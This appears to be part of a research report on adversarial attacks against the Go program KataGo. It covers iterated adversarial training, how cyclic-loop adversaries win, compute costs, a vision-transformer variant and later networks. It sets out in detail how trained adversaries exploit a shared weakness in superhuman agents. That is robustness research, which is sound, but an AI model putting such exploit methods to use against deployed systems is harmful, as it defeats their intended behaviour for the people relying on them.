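Hand-written positions may fall short because people think of too few, and a program could supply more. Tseng and colleagues tried this by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the improved victim.

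The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill. Loops therefore came up far more often than in KataGo's main training run. The training reduced its ordinary strength somewhat. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66 per cent of its games to the network it had started from, but it was still far stronger than any human.

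Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the adversary played badly and in much the same way each time. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries, and the final adversary beat all the earlier victims. Both sides kept what they had learned, so this training did not cycle through strategies.

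The final adversary won 59 per cent of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training it and all the earlier adversaries took 26 per cent as much computation as training the victim. Every adversary used the cyclic attack, but each built the loop differently. One kept a small living group inside it, the next kept a very large group, later ones used kos, and the last settled on a tiny diamond of stones. Capturing the group inside before the adversary captures the loop works against all of them, so the differences would matter little to an amateur who knows this defence.

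A repaired agent should also resist opponents it did not face in training. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim, without access to the victims from earlier rounds.

| Adversary | Started from | Share of victim's training computation | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new adversary | Early checkpoint, before loops | 5% | 81% | 4% |
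| Second new adversary | Original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% |

Both new adversaries learned a cyclic attack. The first leaves many of its own stones open to capture while KataGo builds a long loop. It then threatens to cut the loop at a point that KataGo can protect. Protecting it uses up one of the group's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole group on the next move. KataGo could have avoided this by capturing one of the exposed stones.

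The adversaries did not win only because they searched more than the victim. They searched slightly more at 512 visits, but when Tseng and colleagues cut them to 64 visits, the second new adversary won as often as before, and both still won some games with no search.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that the nine rounds made the victim more robust when it searches. But the new adversaries may have got stuck during training, since the last adversary in the main series shows that the final victim still had weaknesses at 65,536 visits. The original cyclic adversary's win rate also jumped only late in its training. A failed attack is therefore much weaker evidence about the victim's robustness than a successful one.

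The last adversary in the series also won 36 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo network, which it had never played before. That network had learned from hand-written positions and the nine-round victim had learned from games against adversaries, so both repairs left some of the same weakness in place.

### The price of an attack and of a defence

Training the victim to resist a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defence took 282 V100 GPU-days and the attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days.

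This doesn't mean that the defender has the advantage, because an adversary needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't closed. The last round of attack also took only 1,005 GPU-days, while KataGo's developers and volunteers had used more than 21,000 to train the network that the series started from.

The ratio does show that weak adversaries held the defence back. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversaries progressed slowly and reached only low victim visits, so the next victim trained against a weak opponent. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go agent fully robust, but building one would require a much more efficient way of finding them.

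Their other proposal is to make the victim generalise better from each example, so that learning to handle a few kinds of loop would let it handle the rest. The nine rounds produced some generalisation. Over the first four, the victim steadily improved against the adversary trained on the December 2023 network, an opponent it had never faced. It improved no further against that adversary in the remaining five, although it kept meeting new variants of the loop.

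Two other proposed repairs would remove conditions that helped the adversaries. Training against a population of different opponents might expose attacks that self-play misses, and a victim that kept learning during deployment would not be a fixed target. Neither has been tested against the cyclic attack in published work.

### Thousands of loops or one missing idea

Wu thinks people should not read much into the particular loop each adversary builds. Loops differ in size, in how firmly their stones are connected, and in whether they have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided. The player with the loop may be racing to capture an outside group or only trying to make eyes. Kos may add liberties, and there may be another loop inside the first. These features can combine.

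On this account, an adversary learns to exploit one or two combinations that KataGo misjudges and isn't rewarded for finding others. After those are fixed, KataGo still misjudges related combinations, and the next adversary learns to exploit one of them.

Hand-written positions cover such a family thinly, as a rough calculation shows. Ten features with three possibilities each would give 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, combinations. At a rate of 0.08 per cent, 8,000 of ten million self-play games would start from a loop. Most combinations would never appear, and those that did would usually appear in only a few variations. The real features are not independent and some matter more than others, so these numbers are only illustrative.

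Ordinary capturing races also vary widely, and some are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. KataGo handles most of them well because self-play produces them in large numbers. Wu argues that what the network learns from those races does not carry over well enough to loops, which are too rare for it to learn separately.

Tseng and colleagues emphasise KataGo's failure to generalise. They note that amateurs easily learn to recognise a cyclic group, while KataGo still fails after training on many positions where recognising one decides the game. In the Go Magic interview, Wu largely agrees that people need far fewer examples than the network to grasp the idea.

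The two accounts mainly differ in what they imply about adding training examples. If coverage is the main problem, more and better-chosen examples should gradually leave fewer and rarer weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. If the network never forms the right concept, the examples will keep improving its judgement of known loops without making it reliable on new ones.

The evidence so far supports parts of both accounts. KataGo now loses less often at high visits, and each new adversary has to find a somewhat different loop, as Wu's account predicts. But the small differences between the loops in the nine rounds should not have mattered to an agent that understood why such loops are dangerous. This is the pattern expected of a competence gap, though one confined to a single kind of group, since the repaired networks still play ordinary Go far better than any human.

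### A network without convolution

Another way to repair an agent is to change how its network moves information across the board. The page *Vision transformer* on the project's website lists five other programs that have lost to cyclic attacks, all of which use convolutional networks like KataGo's. This pattern fits Wu's liberty-counting hypothesis.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two patches and passes information between all the patches in each of its 16 layers. They trained it from scratch on games it played against itself for 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training compute.

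The result was a strong player that needed a lot of search. At 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was just below the highest human rating on record, and at 65,536 visits it was just above. It won two games against professionals and lost one.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 409 GPU-days, and it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the repaired agents to beat.

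Training the adversary, including the original adversary's training, took almost five times as much computation as training the transformer. The attack looks computationally demanding mostly because the transformer trained so briefly. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of fading as the transformer grew stronger.

A test on an 11-by-11 board suggests that the transformer makes much the same mistake as KataGo. Black was winning a position that contained a loop, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, that estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. With more search, at 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

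Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. This removes one half of Wu's explanation, which combined convolution with a shortage of data. The liberty-counting idea could still hold in a weaker form. A transformer can learn a better method, but it may still add up liberties locally, because that gives the right answer for nearly every group in its training games. Nobody has checked whether the transformer counts this way. It could also be relying on the usual rule for false eyes, which fails on loops too.

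Architecture may still affect how severe the problem is. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with the same settings as the transformer, and it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. They say a much deeper transformer might avoid the weakness, but they doubt a slightly deeper one would, because the transformer also lost to the adversary on 13-by-13 boards, where loops are smaller and should require less depth.

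The mixed network that Ju and colleagues built at first looks like a more successful repair, because it defended loops much better than a purely convolutional network. It was also better at judging ladders, another pattern that stretches across the board. An extra output trained on each network's internal features predicted ladder outcomes correctly 80 per cent of the time for the mixed network and 59 per cent for the convolutional one.

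The mix of convolutional and transformer layers also affects ordinary play. In 9-by-9 Go, the best mixed network won 61 per cent of its games against a set of KataGo networks, while a purely convolutional network won 55 per cent and a pure transformer 40 per cent. Local patterns are important in Go, and the pure transformer probably learned them less efficiently.

However, Ju and colleagues tested the mixed network only against the original adversary, which had trained to beat a different program. The pure transformer also did well against that adversary until Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary. The mixed network may be more robust than either pure type, but no one has trained an adversary against it.

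### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's developers had a stronger network at the time than the May 2024 one used in these experiments. In the same month, they released the first network in a larger series, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to rework their modified version of the program.

KataGo has since become much stronger. In March and April 2026, its training site reported new large networks that an outside researcher contributed with the company ZhiziGo, and one of them now has the site's highest reliable rating. KataGo has also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

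None of these announcements reports a test against a trained adversary. The site's update log covers new networks, software releases and support for boards up to 50 by 50, but not cyclic groups. Its ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks. The site's stated reason for including a variety of networks is to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but a weakness they all share would not lower any network's rating, because none of them is designed to exploit it.

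In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the problem unsolved, and expects that some combination of a large enough loop, liberties and neighbouring groups will still defeat the network.

The 2026 networks probably still have such weaknesses. Larger networks and more training have not removed them before, and the vision transformer shows that changing the architecture does not necessarily remove them either. But the new networks are much stronger and have trained on seeded loops for longer, so we can't assume the old win rates apply to them. No published experiment has trained an adversary against any KataGo network newer than May 2024.
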